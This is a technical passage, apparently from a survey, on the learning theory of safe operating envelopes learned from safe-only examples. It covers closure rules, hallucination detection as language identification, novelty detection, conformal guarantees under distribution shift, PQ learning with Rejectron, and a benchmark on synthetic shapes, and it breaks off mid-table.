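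In the second world, one state chosen at random is unsafe, and deployment visits it half the time. Because the log contains only safe inputs, it omits those visits and looks like a log from the first world that happened to miss that state. A method that does well in the first world will therefore accept the unsafe state about nine times in ten, and will then be wrong on half of all deployment inputs. The closure rule, by contrast, rejects at least 99 per cent of safe inputs in the first world, because for half-planes the closure is the convex hull of the log, which contains none of the missing states on the circle. The same is true for a log of any fixed size, because the circle can hold as many states as we like.

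Partial knowledge of the boundary can remove the difficulty. If engineers know the direction of the boundary line but not its position, the allowed half-planes are nested and their intersections are half-planes of the same kind. Then 59 independent examples guarantee no false inclusions and, with 95 per cent confidence, at most 5 per cent false exclusions.

### Adding a reference sample or chosen tests

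The circle argument relies on deployment concentrating on a single unsafe state. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, limit such concentration. Besides the safe examples, their learner receives unlabelled inputs from a reference distribution R, and the deployment distribution D must satisfy

D(A) ≤ (1/σ) R(A)^(1/q)

for every set of inputs A, with known constants 0 < σ ≤ 1 and q ≥ 1. With q = 1 and σ = 1/2, no set of inputs can be more than twice as likely in deployment as in the reference. Every class with a finite VC dimension V then becomes learnable, half-planes included. The number of samples needed from each source is of order (V + log(1/δ))/(εσ)^(2q), ignoring logarithmic factors.

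The method searches for an allowed region that contains nearly all the safe examples and as few reference inputs as possible. A single search can fail when the reference covers inputs that never occur in deployment. The learner therefore repeats the search about 1/ε times, each time keeping only the reference inputs where the previous result has no guarantee, and outputs the intersection of the results. This intersection may not itself be an allowed region. The learner cannot distinguish a half-plane from an intersection of six half-planes when both produce the same samples, which can happen.

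A poor reference greatly increases what the guarantee requires. With ε = 0.05, σ = 1/2 and q = 1, the factor 1/(εσ)^(2q) is 1,600. If some deployment states are a thousand times as common as in the reference, σ falls to 0.001 and the factor rises to 400 million. Spreading reference inputs evenly over all physically possible states is therefore a poor choice when real traffic concentrates on a few of them.

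Another remedy is to let the learner choose inputs and ask whether they are safe. In Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper, which researchers usually credit with founding this branch of learning theory, the learner received only positive examples but could query any input, and its envelope could not include any unsafe input. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues proved in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) that queries make half-planes and their equivalents in any number of dimensions learnable.

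In the plane, their method takes the convex hull of the safe examples. At each corner of the hull, it extends the two adjoining edges into a wedge and closes the wedge with a third line, making a triangle that contains all the examples. It then queries the triangle's three corners. If all three are safe, the whole triangle is safe, because a half-plane that contains three points also contains the triangle between them. At least one triangle must pass. If the true boundary slid towards the hull without turning until it touched a corner, the wedge at that corner would open away from the boundary, so the third line can close it inside the safe half-plane. Triangles have a bounded VC dimension, so the number of examples needed to keep false exclusions rare doesn't depend on how many corners the hull has.

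Some simple classes can't be learned even with queries. Hanneke and colleagues consider an infinite set of inputs that are either all safe or all safe except one. This class has a VC dimension of 1, but it isn't learnable in Valiant's model because no finite number of queries can rule out a single bad input somewhere else. Half-spaces also aren't learnable when every variable is either on or off and the learner can query only such inputs. A flat boundary can then separate any one combination of settings from the rest, and the number of combinations doubles with each added variable.

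An engineer queries the compressed collision-avoidance networks by comparing them with the original policy in a chosen state. The comparison can reveal a failure, so an engineer who can make queries is no longer limited to positive examples.

### Envelopes that must have an approved shape

Engineers may also want the envelope to have the same form as the regions they allow. A learner that always outputs a member of H is called *proper*. A learner for boxes can be proper because the closure of a set of examples is itself a box, but for many classes the closure is not a member of the class. In 1987 Balas Natarajan showed that a proper learner can avoid all false inclusions only if the class is closed under intersection. He conjectured that this condition is necessary even when the learner may make a few false inclusions.

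Ben-David and colleagues refuted the conjecture with a class of regions on the whole numbers. The safe region is {1}, {2} or {1, 2, i} for some i of at least 3. If a log contains many 1s and many 2s but nothing else, a third input must be safe, but the learner can't tell which from the log. The closure {1, 2} is not an allowed region, so the learner outputs {1, 2, M}, drawing M at random from N candidates. Each unsafe input enters the envelope with probability at most 1/N, so the expected rate of false inclusion under D is at most 1/N for any D.

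They also proved that a proper learner exists exactly when H has finite VC dimension and meets a condition they call *uniform exterior separability*. This condition requires that for every η > 0, there is a number M such that any possible set of examples has a list of M allowed regions, all containing the examples, in which no input outside the closure appears in more than a fraction η of the regions. The learner picks one region from the list at random. This protects a deployed system less than it may seem to, because the draw happens only once. If the chosen region contains an unsafe input that comes up often in deployment, the system relies on the model every time.

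Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, constructed a class of VC dimension 2 for which the standard axioms of mathematics (ZFC) can neither prove nor refute that a deterministic proper learner, one that uses no randomness, exists. The result requires an enormous infinite set of inputs. On every countable set, which covers anything a digital sensor can record, three conditions determine whether such a learner exists: the two conditions for random learners and a requirement that the closure of each single safe input be an allowed region. The independence result therefore does not limit practical envelopes.

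### Detecting hallucinations from correct statements

A similar difficulty appears in *language identification*, which E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967. A language here is a set of strings, and the unknown language K belongs to a known list of candidates. A learner sees the members of K one at a time, in any order, and after each one guesses which candidate is K. It succeeds if its guess eventually becomes correct and stays correct.

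Suppose the strings are whole numbers, and K is either all of them or just the numbers from 1 to some m. An adversary can show 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses "all numbers". The adversary then repeats the numbers already shown until the learner guesses that K stops there, shows the next number, and starts again. If the learner keeps switching between these guesses, the adversary eventually shows every number, but the learner never settles on an answer. If the learner stops switching, its final guess is wrong for the K that matches what the adversary is then showing. An engineer who has seen a model pass at every tested speed faces the same choice between "safe at all speeds" and "safe up to the highest speed tested".

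In 1980, Dana Angluin found that a learner can succeed exactly when each candidate language has a finite *tell-tale* set of its own strings that no smaller candidate inside that language fully contains. In the number example, the language of all numbers has no tell-tale set, because every finite set of numbers is contained in some candidate that stops at m. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) notes that even the regular languages, the kind that simple pattern-matching programs recognise, cannot be identified from positive examples.

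Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, connect this problem to language models. They let K be the set of correct statements and G the set of statements a model can produce, and define the model as hallucinating if G contains anything outside K. A detector sees the correct statements one at a time, can check whether any given statement is in G, and must eventually settle correctly on whether the model hallucinates. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues prove that such a detector exists exactly when K is identifiable from positive examples.

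One direction of the proof uses an identifier to build a detector. The detector takes the current guess for K and searches a growing list of statements for one that is in G but outside the guess. The other direction uses a detector to build an identifier, which must eliminate two kinds of wrong candidate. Some lack a correct statement, which eventually appears among the examples and rules them out. Others contain all of K and something more, so no correct statement ever contradicts them. The identifier runs the detector on each of these as if it were a model's output, and the detector eventually reports a hallucination. An envelope that is too large is like these oversized candidates, because safe examples never contradict it.

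The theorem does allow some detectors. Suppose the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually equals the number whose multiples make up K and stays there, so K is identifiable and, by Karbasi and colleagues' theorem, a detector exists. Their paper mistakenly uses this list as an example where no detector exists.

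Labelled errors make detection possible for every countable list of candidates. The theorem assumes that the detector eventually sees every possible statement with a correct label, so it can report a hallucination as soon as a statement labelled false turns out to be in G. The theorem does not bound how long this takes, and how many labelled errors a practical detector would need is an open question.

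Text generation shows the same contrast. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that a learner can always reach a point after which it produces only new strings from K. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) showed that covering all of K without errors is impossible for most lists of candidates, at least for a large class of generators that includes next-token predictors. With negative examples, it becomes possible for every countable list. Staying inside part of a valid region can therefore be much easier than finding all of it.

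### What rejecting unfamiliar inputs assumes

In practice, engineers rarely specify a class of allowed regions. They fit a density or distance measure to the safe examples and reject inputs in sparse areas, which seems to require no assumption about failures. Nearest-neighbour distance works much like density, since inputs far from their nearest safe examples usually lie in sparse areas.

Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, show that rejecting low-density inputs implicitly assumes that unsafe inputs are spread uniformly over the space. Let p(x) be the density of safe inputs and u(x) the density of unsafe ones. If both were known, the envelope with the fewest false inclusions for a given false-exclusion rate would reject the inputs where u(x)/p(x) is highest, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests. If u is constant, the ratio is highest exactly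 where p is lowest, so rejecting low-density inputs is optimal.

Low-density rejection can work well or very badly, depending on where the failures are. Suppose safe inputs follow a standard normal distribution and the envelope may reject 10 per cent of them. Low-density rejection then excludes everything more than 1.645 from zero. If failures are uniform between −10 and 10, it catches about 84 per cent of them. If they follow a normal distribution centred on zero with half the standard deviation, it catches only 0.1 per cent, while rejecting inputs at random would catch 10 per cent. The best rule here rejects the most common inputs, those within 0.126 of zero, and catches about 20 per cent of failures. A collision-avoidance network that switches advisories slightly too late could also have failures concentrated among common inputs if aircraft often fly through the states near the switch.

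Whether a distribution is uniform depends on the coordinates, as its density does. Failures spread evenly over a network's internal vectors may be very uneven over altitude and time, so choosing a learned representation also means assuming where failures are likely to occur.

Methods that treat evenly spread artificial points as negatives make the uniform-failure assumption explicitly, but a method can also make it implicitly without using artificial points. *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (El-Yaniv and Nisenson, 2010) uses artificial negatives to implement low-density rejection.

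One defence of low-density rejection is that it protects against the worst case. In *Optimal Single-Class Classification Strategies*, El-Yaniv and Nisenson modelled this as a game in which the learner knows the safe distribution exactly and an adversary chooses the distribution of failures. They proved that low-density rejection gives the best worst-case result if the learner's decisions are deterministic and the adversary's options meet two symmetry conditions. First, if the adversary can make failures favour the more common of two inputs, it must also be able to make them favour the rarer one at least as strongly. Second, it must be able to swap the failure probabilities of two equally common inputs.

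If engineers know something that breaks the first symmetry, low-density rejection can be the wrong choice. In one of the paper's examples, three inputs have probabilities of 0.06, 0.09 and 0.85 under the safe distribution, and the learner may reject at most 10 per cent of safe inputs. It can reject the first input or the second, but not both. Low-density rejection rejects the first because it is rarer. If failures are known to involve the second input more often than the first, rejecting the second is better, even though it is more common in safe operation.

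"Worst-case optimal" can also be a very weak guarantee. An adversary that may choose any distribution can put every failure on an input that the envelope accepts, so every deterministic rule that accepts anything has a worst-case false-inclusion rate of 100 per cent. Low-density rejection is then optimal only because no deterministic rule does better. A learner that randomly rejects each input with a probability of 10 per cent would catch 10 per cent of the failures on average. To get a useful guarantee, El-Yaniv and Nisenson require the failure distribution to differ from the safe one by a minimum amount, but safe examples alone cannot establish whether real failures meet that requirement. Scott and Blanchard avoid this requirement by using unlabelled inputs that include some failures, but their approach depends on how deployment inputs relate to the original data.

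### Which assumptions an engineer could check

Engineers can partly check the shape of the safe region, but safe examples are a weak test of it. Any finite set of examples fits inside some box, so no log of successes can show that the true region isn't a box. Tests inside the envelope can show that an assumed shape is wrong. In the two-cluster example, a convex safe region would mean that the network is right at 500 feet, and one comparison with the original policy could disprove that. If 299 independent tests drawn at random from inside the envelope all pass, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that failures make up less than 1 per cent of the distribution they sampled, though a small unsafe pocket could still remain.

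Engineers can check whether deployment data violate the smoothness condition of Lee and colleagues for a given σ, but passing the check doesn't prove that the condition holds. If a region contains 10 per cent of deployment inputs but only 0.1 per cent of reference inputs, then with q = 1, σ cannot exceed 0.01. Even if the two distributions agree on a few large regions, there may be a small one where deployment inputs are far more concentrated. The comparison must also use all deployment inputs, because a log of safe inputs omits the states where a dangerous concentration could occur.

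Engineers need failures to test the uniform-failure assumption. If a simulator finds 20 failures, and an envelope calibrated to accept 90 per cent of safe inputs accepts 15 of those failures, then the failures are clearly not concentrated in unfamiliar areas, and adding more safe examples is unlikely to help. If the envelope rejects all 20, the result is encouraging only for the kinds of failure that the simulator can produce. If engineers have no failures and cannot choose test inputs, they have to base the assumption on knowledge of the system, such as a physical reason why the model's error can only grow as speed increases.

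## What theory guarantees when deployment inputs change

Conformal calibration limits the false-exclusion rate only while safe inputs in deployment are exchangeable with the held-out safe examples. If every aircraft starts flying faster than any in the log, an envelope calibrated to reject 10 per cent of safe inputs may reject all of them. Calibration does not limit false inclusions, so a change in unsafe inputs can raise the false-inclusion rate even while the guarantee holds.

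### How far the false-exclusion rate can move

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that a shift can change the coverage of a conformal method by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of scores. If an envelope's false-exclusion rate is limited to 10 per cent and the distance is 0.25, the rate can therefore reach 35 per cent after the shift. Estimating the distance without knowing the two densities is impractical, so engineers can rarely calculate this bound.

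The bound depends on the scores, which can stay the same when the inputs change. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses this point for a more general method that weights the calibration examples. A fleet could change completely without affecting the false-exclusion rate, provided its new states were as far from the positive examples as the old ones.

Total variation distance can also overstate how much the rejection rate will change. If engineers round the held-out distances to whole feet but not the deployment distances, the two sets share almost no values and their total variation distance is 1, although the rejection rate hardly changes. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives bounds based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. This distance is small in the rounding example.

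Engineers who know how safe traffic has changed can correct for the change by reweighting the held-out examples. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) gives the example of benign prompts from a selected group of people, which may differ from those of ordinary users. The correction weights each held-out example by the ratio of its density in deployment to its density in the calibration data. If night flights make up 20 per cent of the held-out examples but 60 per cent of safe deployment, each night example gets a weight of 3 and each day example a weight of 0.5. Reweighting cannot help if the held-out set contains no night flights. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) explains that the weighted scores lose a property that the standard correction for multiple tests requires, so screening many inputs at once needs a special procedure.

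### Four kinds of change

Deployment can change in at least four ways that matter to an envelope:

- Safe inputs move outside the envelope in a benign shift.
- Unsafe inputs become more common without moving.
- Unsafe inputs move inside the envelope.
- The same input stops being safe, because engineers have updated the model or because its surroundings have changed.

The table uses invented rates. At first, 1 per cent of traffic is unsafe, and the envelope accepts 90 per cent of safe inputs and 4 per cent of unsafe ones. In the last row, 5 per cent of previously safe inputs become unsafe, at the same rate inside and outside the envelope.

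| Situation | Unsafe share of traffic | Safe inputs accepted | Unsafe inputs accepted | All inputs rejected | Unsafe share of accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 1% | 90% | 4% | 10.9% | 0.04% |
| Safe inputs move outside | 1% | 50% | 4% | 50.5% | 0.08% |
| Unsafe inputs become common | 30% | 90% | 4% | 35.8% | 1.9% |
| Unsafe inputs become common and move inside | 30% | 90% | 60% | 19.0% | 22% |
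| Some safe inputs become unsafe | 6% | 90% | 76% | 10.9% | 5.0% |

The false-exclusion rate stays at 10 per cent in every row except the one where safe inputs move outside the operating region. The calibration guarantee therefore still holds even when more than a fifth of the accepted inputs are unsafe.

Some of these changes can be detected from the distance score, but the score does not rank them by danger. When safe inputs move outside the region, rejections rise to about half of all inputs, although the accepted inputs are almost as safe as before. Rejections also rise when unsafe inputs become common, because most unsafe inputs are still outside the region. If those unsafe inputs then move inside, the rejection rate falls from 35.8 to 19.0 per cent while the unsafe share of accepted inputs grows about twelvefold. An operator watching only the rejection rate could think conditions were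 improving.

The distance score depends only on the input, so when a previously safe input becomes unsafe, its score and the decision to accept or reject it stay the same. Detecting this change requires new checks of the model's behaviour, or a record that someone has updated the model or changed the system around it.

### When detection is impossible

An envelope is a kind of *out-of-distribution (OOD) detector*, a method that scores how much an input differs from the reference data. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies when such a detector can be learned from in-distribution data alone. Its results apply to envelopes if we treat safe inputs as in-distribution and unsafe inputs as OOD. Deployment mixes the two, and the learner doesn't know what share of inputs are unsafe or where they lie. Detection is learnable if the detector's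 expected error approaches the lowest that any detector in its class can achieve as the number of safe examples grows, at a rate that holds for every allowed pair of safe and unsafe distributions.

If all pairs of safe and unsafe input distributions are allowed, detection is not learnable for any class that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting. The difficulty comes from overlap, where the same input can be safe or unsafe. This can happen when the input description omits something important, such as the intruder's vertical rate. Suppose one recorded state accounts for 20 per cent of safe inputs and 50 per cent of unsafe ones. If 1 per cent of traffic is unsafe, accepting the state misclassifies 0.5 per cent of traffic and rejecting it misclassifies 19.8 per cent. If 60 per cent is unsafe, the figures are 30 per cent and 8 per cent. The safe log is the same in both cases, so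 the learner cannot tell which decision is better.

Fang and colleagues prove that even when safe and unsafe inputs don't overlap, detection remains unlearnable if the class of detectors meets three conditions: its VC dimension is finite; for any given input, it contains a detector that rejects that input; and there is no limit on how many inputs its detectors can accept. Fully connected neural networks on continuous inputs meet these conditions. A class with a finite VC dimension can't represent every possible boundary, so some arrangements of safe and unsafe inputs again force a trade-off that depends on the unknown share of unsafe inputs.

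Detection becomes learnable for large enough networks when there are finitely many possible inputs and safe and unsafe inputs do not overlap. But the networks must then be able to represent practically every possible detector, so any input missing from the log could be unsafe, and learning succeeds only if the log covers nearly all safe traffic. If the 55,296,000 cells of the full collision-avoidance grid were all safe and equally common, covering 95 per cent of them would take about 166 million independent records.

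The problem remains when detectors are scored by the area under the ROC curve, even though that measure doesn't depend on the proportion of inputs that are unsafe. The best ranking of inputs still depends on where the unsafe ones are, and Fang and colleagues prove similar impossibility theorems for this measure.

The positive results require some knowledge of the failures. If there are finitely many possible safe distributions, detection is learnable exactly when each one has a single detector that is nearly the best possible both on the safe inputs and on every unsafe distribution that could accompany them. If the input space is bounded and there is a known minimum gap between safe and unsafe inputs, detectors based on nearest-neighbour distance approach the best possible error, provided the classes of the safe inputs are learnable.

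### When the required sample size is unknown

Fang and colleagues require one sample size to work for every allowed pair of distributions. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call this *uniform* learnability and also study a *non-uniform* version, in which the learner must eventually stop with a good detector but nobody has to know beforehand how many examples it will need.

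If engineers know only that safe and unsafe inputs don't overlap, even non-uniform learning is impossible. When a share α of traffic is unsafe, no method can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) for every pair of distributions. With 10 per cent unsafe traffic, this limit is 9 per cent, barely better than the 10 per cent error from accepting every input. The proof uses safe regions that each contain every number from 0 to 1 except one. The class of these regions has a VC dimension of 1, which disproves an earlier conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough for learning when some detector in the class makes no errors.

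A known gap τ between safe and unsafe inputs makes non-uniform learning possible with the union of balls. Balls of radius τ around the safe examples contain no unsafe inputs, so the only possible error is excluding safe inputs. Engineers can estimate how often this happens from fresh safe examples, and keep collecting data until nearly all the fresh examples fall inside a ball. They don't need unsafe examples to decide when to stop, but they do need some other reason to believe the gap exists, and it doesn't exist for a network that switches advisories slightly too late.

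If the width of the safe region is also limited, a fixed sample size is enough to keep the expected false-exclusion rate below a chosen level. Suppose the region is divided into N cells so small that a ball around any point in a cell covers the whole cell. A cell with probability p is still empty after n examples with probability at most e^(−pn), so it contributes at most p·e^(−pn) to the expected rate. Each contribution is at most 1/(en), so the total is at most N/(en). If the region is ten times as wide as the gap in each direction, 225 cells are enough in two dimensions, and about 1,660 examples bring the expected rate below 5 per cent. In five dimensions, the same calculation gives 6.4 million cells and 47 million examples.

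Garov and Chaudhuri also replace the gap with a limit on how quickly the density of unsafe inputs can change. If safe and unsafe inputs don't overlap, this density is zero at every safe example, so there can be little unsafe probability nearby. For example, if inputs lie on a line and the density rises by at most 1 per unit of distance, the inputs within 0.1 of a safe example contain at most 1 per cent of the unsafe probability. Small enough balls around safe examples therefore contain almost no unsafe probability. Alternatively, one can assume that the safe region is convex and that safe inputs have a density, which prevents them from concentrating on the region's boundary. The convex hull of the safe examples then eventually fills the region as the sample grows, but in two or more dimensions no fixed sample size is enough for every such region.

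All these results assume that safe inputs in deployment have the same distribution as those in the log. They cover arbitrary new failures but not a change in the distribution of safe inputs.

### Learning from unlabelled deployment inputs

Engineers can often collect deployment inputs before anyone has checked the model on them. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) uses such inputs in a framework called *PQ learning*. The learner receives labelled inputs from a training distribution P and unlabelled inputs from a deployment distribution Q, and the two distributions may differ in any way. It returns a classifier and a set S of inputs on which to use the classifier, and rejects inputs outside S.

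With high probability, the learner must keep two rates low: the share of deployment inputs that it accepts and misclassifies, and the share of training inputs that it rejects. The deployment rejection rate can have no fixed limit, because the learner may have to reject everything if the training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q don't overlap. However, this rate is at most the training rejection rate plus the total variation distance between P and Q.

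The training labels need not include failures. If every training input is labelled "safe" and the classifier labels everything safe, its errors on deployment inputs are exactly the unsafe inputs it accepts. The learner still needs a class C of possible safe regions that contains the true one, as in positive-only learning.

### How Rejectron works

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, *Rejectron*, proceeds as follows:

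1. Train a classifier h on the labelled inputs, and start by accepting everything.
2. Search C for an alternative classifier c that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on as many accepted deployment inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the deployment sample, reject all inputs where c and h disagree and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop.

An ordinary training algorithm can do the search if it finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any data set. For n training inputs, Rejectron builds a data set with n + 1 copies of each training input, labeled by h, and one copy of each accepted deployment input, given the opposite of h's label. Misclassifying one training input then adds more errors than disagreeing with h on all n deployment inputs could remove. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the deployment sample, so there are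 at most 1/ε rounds.

Rejectron can select the true labelling rule f as an alternative to h, since f agrees with h on all the training data. If h mislabelled accepted inputs making up more than a fraction ε of the sample, f would disagree with h on those inputs and the algorithm could not stop. Rejectron rarely rejects new inputs from the training distribution because the final set S contains every training example and is defined by a limited number of classifiers from C.

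Suppose engineers assume that the safe altitude differences form an interval, and the log contains successes throughout 0–200 feet. In deployment, 40 per cent of inputs are between 450 and 500 feet. The classifier h labels everything safe, but a classifier that labels only 0–200 feet safe also fits the log, and it differs from h on 40 per cent of the deployment sample. This exceeds the threshold ε, set to 5 per cent, so Rejectron rejects the new inputs even if the shift is benign.

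If only 2 per cent of deployment inputs were between 450 and 500 feet, Rejectron would accept them all, and the error would be within the limit even if every one were unsafe. A distance envelope would reject these inputs however rare they were. PQ learning limits the total share of errors, so it may accept an obviously unfamiliar input if there are few others like it.

### Why the learner must see deployment inputs

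If the set of accepted inputs is chosen before deployment and contains one input that the classifier gets wrong, the error rate can be close to 100%, because deployment may consist almost entirely of that input. A learner that has a sample of deployment inputs can detect that this input is unusually frequent and reject it.

This also explains how PQ learning can handle half-planes, which cannot be learned from positive examples alone. In the circle example, the unsafe state would appear thousands of times in an unlabelled deployment sample but never in the safe log. Some half-plane contains the whole log and excludes the unsafe state, so Rejectron would reject that state.

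Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters and built a deployment set in which half the inputs were near-copies of letters that a classifier had got wrong. SelectiveNet, which chooses what to reject without seeing deployment inputs, had an error rate of 76.8 per cent on this set, compared with 0.8 per cent on a set that mixed lower-case letters with capitals. A simple method related to Rejectron learns to distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs. In both tests, it had a low error rate and rejected few training letters.

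The theoretical guarantee needs large samples. With n inputs from each distribution, VC dimension d and failure probability δ, Rejectron's deployment error is at most 2ε* and its training rejection rate at most ε*, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For half-planes (d = 3), with 100,000 inputs of each kind and 95 per cent confidence, ε* is about 5.5 per cent, so the error limit is about 11 per cent of deployment traffic. Halving that limit takes roughly four times as much data, and provably no method can improve on this square-root rate for every class.

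Learning is faster when each rejection carries a fixed penalty. In *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) choose which inputs to reject by minimising the worst-case loss over all labelling rules that fit the training data. If a rejection adds a loss of *a* and an error adds a loss of 1, the expected loss is at most *a* times the total variation distance, plus 2*d* log₂(3*n*)/*n*. With *a* = 0.1, a distance of 0.3, *d* = 3 and *n* = 10,000, this bound is about 0.039. Setting *a* requires knowing what happens after a rejection.

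### The labelling rule must stay fixed

PQ learning allows any change in the distribution of inputs, as long as the correct label for each input stays the same. It therefore covers safe inputs moving outside the envelope, and unsafe inputs becoming more common or moving inside. It does not cover a software update that makes the model fail on states where it used to work. The old "safe" labels then no longer describe the model in use, and this change cannot be detected from unlabelled inputs.

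Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give an error bound that allows some disagreement between the old and new labels. Take the rule in the class with the lowest combined error on training and deployment, and let λ_train and λ_test be its two error rates. If the learner may reject a share η of training inputs, its deployment error is at most

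λ_test + (λ_train + m)/η + ε,

where m is the lowest training error of any rule in the class. If the old labels fit a rule perfectly and that rule is wrong on 5 per cent of deployment inputs, the bound is 5 per cent plus ε. Imperfect training labels are more costly. With λ_train and m both at 1 per cent, λ_test at 2 per cent and η at 10 per cent, it is 22 per cent plus ε. Nobody can estimate λ_test from unlabelled inputs, so using the bound still requires some checks of the model in deployment.

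### Faster algorithms

Rejectron needs a training algorithm that finds the best classifier even when none fits the data perfectly, which can be computationally very hard. In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) showed that a weaker learner is enough, one that almost never makes one chosen kind of error. They also explain why separating training inputs from deployment inputs directly can fail. Suppose C consists of the half-planes whose boundaries pass through the origin. The training inputs are u and −u, and deployment adds v and −v in another direction. Every such boundary puts opposite points on opposite sides, so no half-plane in C can contain both deployment points and neither training point. Their *Slice-and-Dice* algorithm first divides the inputs by predicted label. Each part then has only one training point and one deployment point, which a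 half-plane in C can separate.

Even this tool is hard to build for some simple classes if the training distribution can be anything. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, avoid this difficulty by assuming a known type of training distribution, such as a Gaussian. Their algorithm finds and rejects regions where deployment inputs are far more common than they would be under the training distribution.

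Chandrasekaran and colleagues extended this approach to more complicated rules, such as those that count an input as safe if it meets any one of s sets of conditions. For such rules on d on-off variables, with uniformly distributed training inputs, they reduced the running time from about d^√s to d^O(log² s). Their algorithm looks for a polynomial whose values, among inputs with the same predicted label, are much larger on average in deployment than in training. It rejects the inputs where the polynomial is largest and repeats the search. The assumption about training inputs is restrictive, since a real flight log has strongly dependent variables and doesn't resemble a uniform or Gaussian sample.

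The learner may instead reject the whole deployment distribution when it detects a shift. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows how to turn an efficient learner of this kind into an efficient PQ learner, even though deciding which individual inputs to reject seems much harder.

### Testing whether a shift is harmful

Operators may want one alarm for a batch of deployment inputs instead of a decision about each input. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) adapts PQ learning for this purpose. Its test, the Detectron, trains new classifiers to agree with the deployed model on its training data and disagree with it on the deployment batch. It then trains a second group to disagree on a fresh batch from the training distribution. If disagreement is much easier to produce on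 the deployment batch, the training data don't determine the model's answers on that batch.

This test can ignore some benign shifts that a distance score would flag. If an image classifier's design makes it insensitive to small movements of an object, its alternatives will share that property and are unlikely to disagree about shifted images. However, alternatives trained the same way may also share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove the model is right.

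*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) calibrates a disagreement test for large pretrained models that make predictions from tables of data. The conformal guarantee limits only false alarms. The test's power to detect a harmful shift depends on how far the shift separates the test scores from those under normal conditions.

### Learning when to stop during a task

A model's output can also affect its later inputs. If a pilot follows an advisory to climb, the aircraft's next state is different than if the pilot had descended. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to such sequences. The learner sees an expert's states and actions in a training environment, but only the expert's states in a new environment. It must rarely stop early in the training environment, and in the new one it must perform nearly as well as the expert until it stops.

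The *SeqRejectron* algorithm chooses one policy that fits the demonstrations, along with a small set of others that also fit, called validators. It follows the chosen policy until a validator selects a different action. A ranking argument like the one behind conformal calibration determines the number of validators. If 19 validators and the true expert were 20 random draws from the same distribution over policies, the probability that the expert would disagree with the chosen policy before any validator did would be at most 5 per cent. The expert is not a random draw, but a result from game theory shows that some way of choosing the validators gives the same protection against any fixed policy that fits the demonstrations.

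If the expert doesn't randomise and the total possible loss stays fixed, the number of demonstrations needed doesn't grow with the length of the task. Applying Rejectron separately at each step would make that number grow with the square of the length, a factor of 1,600 for an encounter of 40 states.

The guarantee requires recordings of the expert in the new environment, so it cannot cover conditions the expert has never faced. The basic version also assumes that the expert follows the same policy in both environments, although an extension allows some difference. The guarantee covers only what happens before the learner stops. If a collision-avoidance system stops giving advisories halfway through an encounter, the aircraft still have to pass each other safely, so engineers need separate evidence that the fallback can ensure this from the state in which it takes over.

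## Tests against a known true region, from synthetic shapes to aircraft collision avoidance

If researchers choose the true region themselves, they know whether each test point lies inside it, so they can measure false inclusions as well as false exclusions. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, tested their kernel method this way on geometric shapes and on states from aircraft collision avoidance. They counted a point as unsafe if it lay outside the chosen region, and did not check whether a network gave the right advisory.

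### Five synthetic shapes

Four of the shapes are two-dimensional and fit in a square with sides of length 10: the square with one corner missing, a ring, two separate discs, and a curved band. The fifth is a five-dimensional cube with some corners cut off by a flat boundary and a sphere. For each shape, Christensen and colleagues drew 1,000 examples evenly from inside it and 100,000 test points evenly from a box twice as wide in every dimension.

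They compared their method with six others. Three were the convex hull, the distance to the fifth-nearest example and the one-class support vector machine. The other three were kernel density estimation, a Gaussian mixture and an isolation forest. Kernel density estimation adds up identical Gaussians, one centred on each example, while a Gaussian mixture fits a few larger ones to the whole data set. An isolation forest splits the space at random and treats a point as unfamiliar if it takes only a few splits to separate it from the examples.

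The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve. The last row is the share of test points inside each shape, calculated from the shape's size. An uninformative score would have roughly this area under the curve.

| Method | Square, one corner missing | Ring | Two discs | Curved band | Five-dimensional shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.882 |
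| Kernel density estimation | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.692 |
| Kernel affinity | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.856 |
| Fifth-nearest-neighbour distance | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.984 | 0.970 | 0.854 |
| Isolation forest | 0.952 | 0.918 | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.675 |
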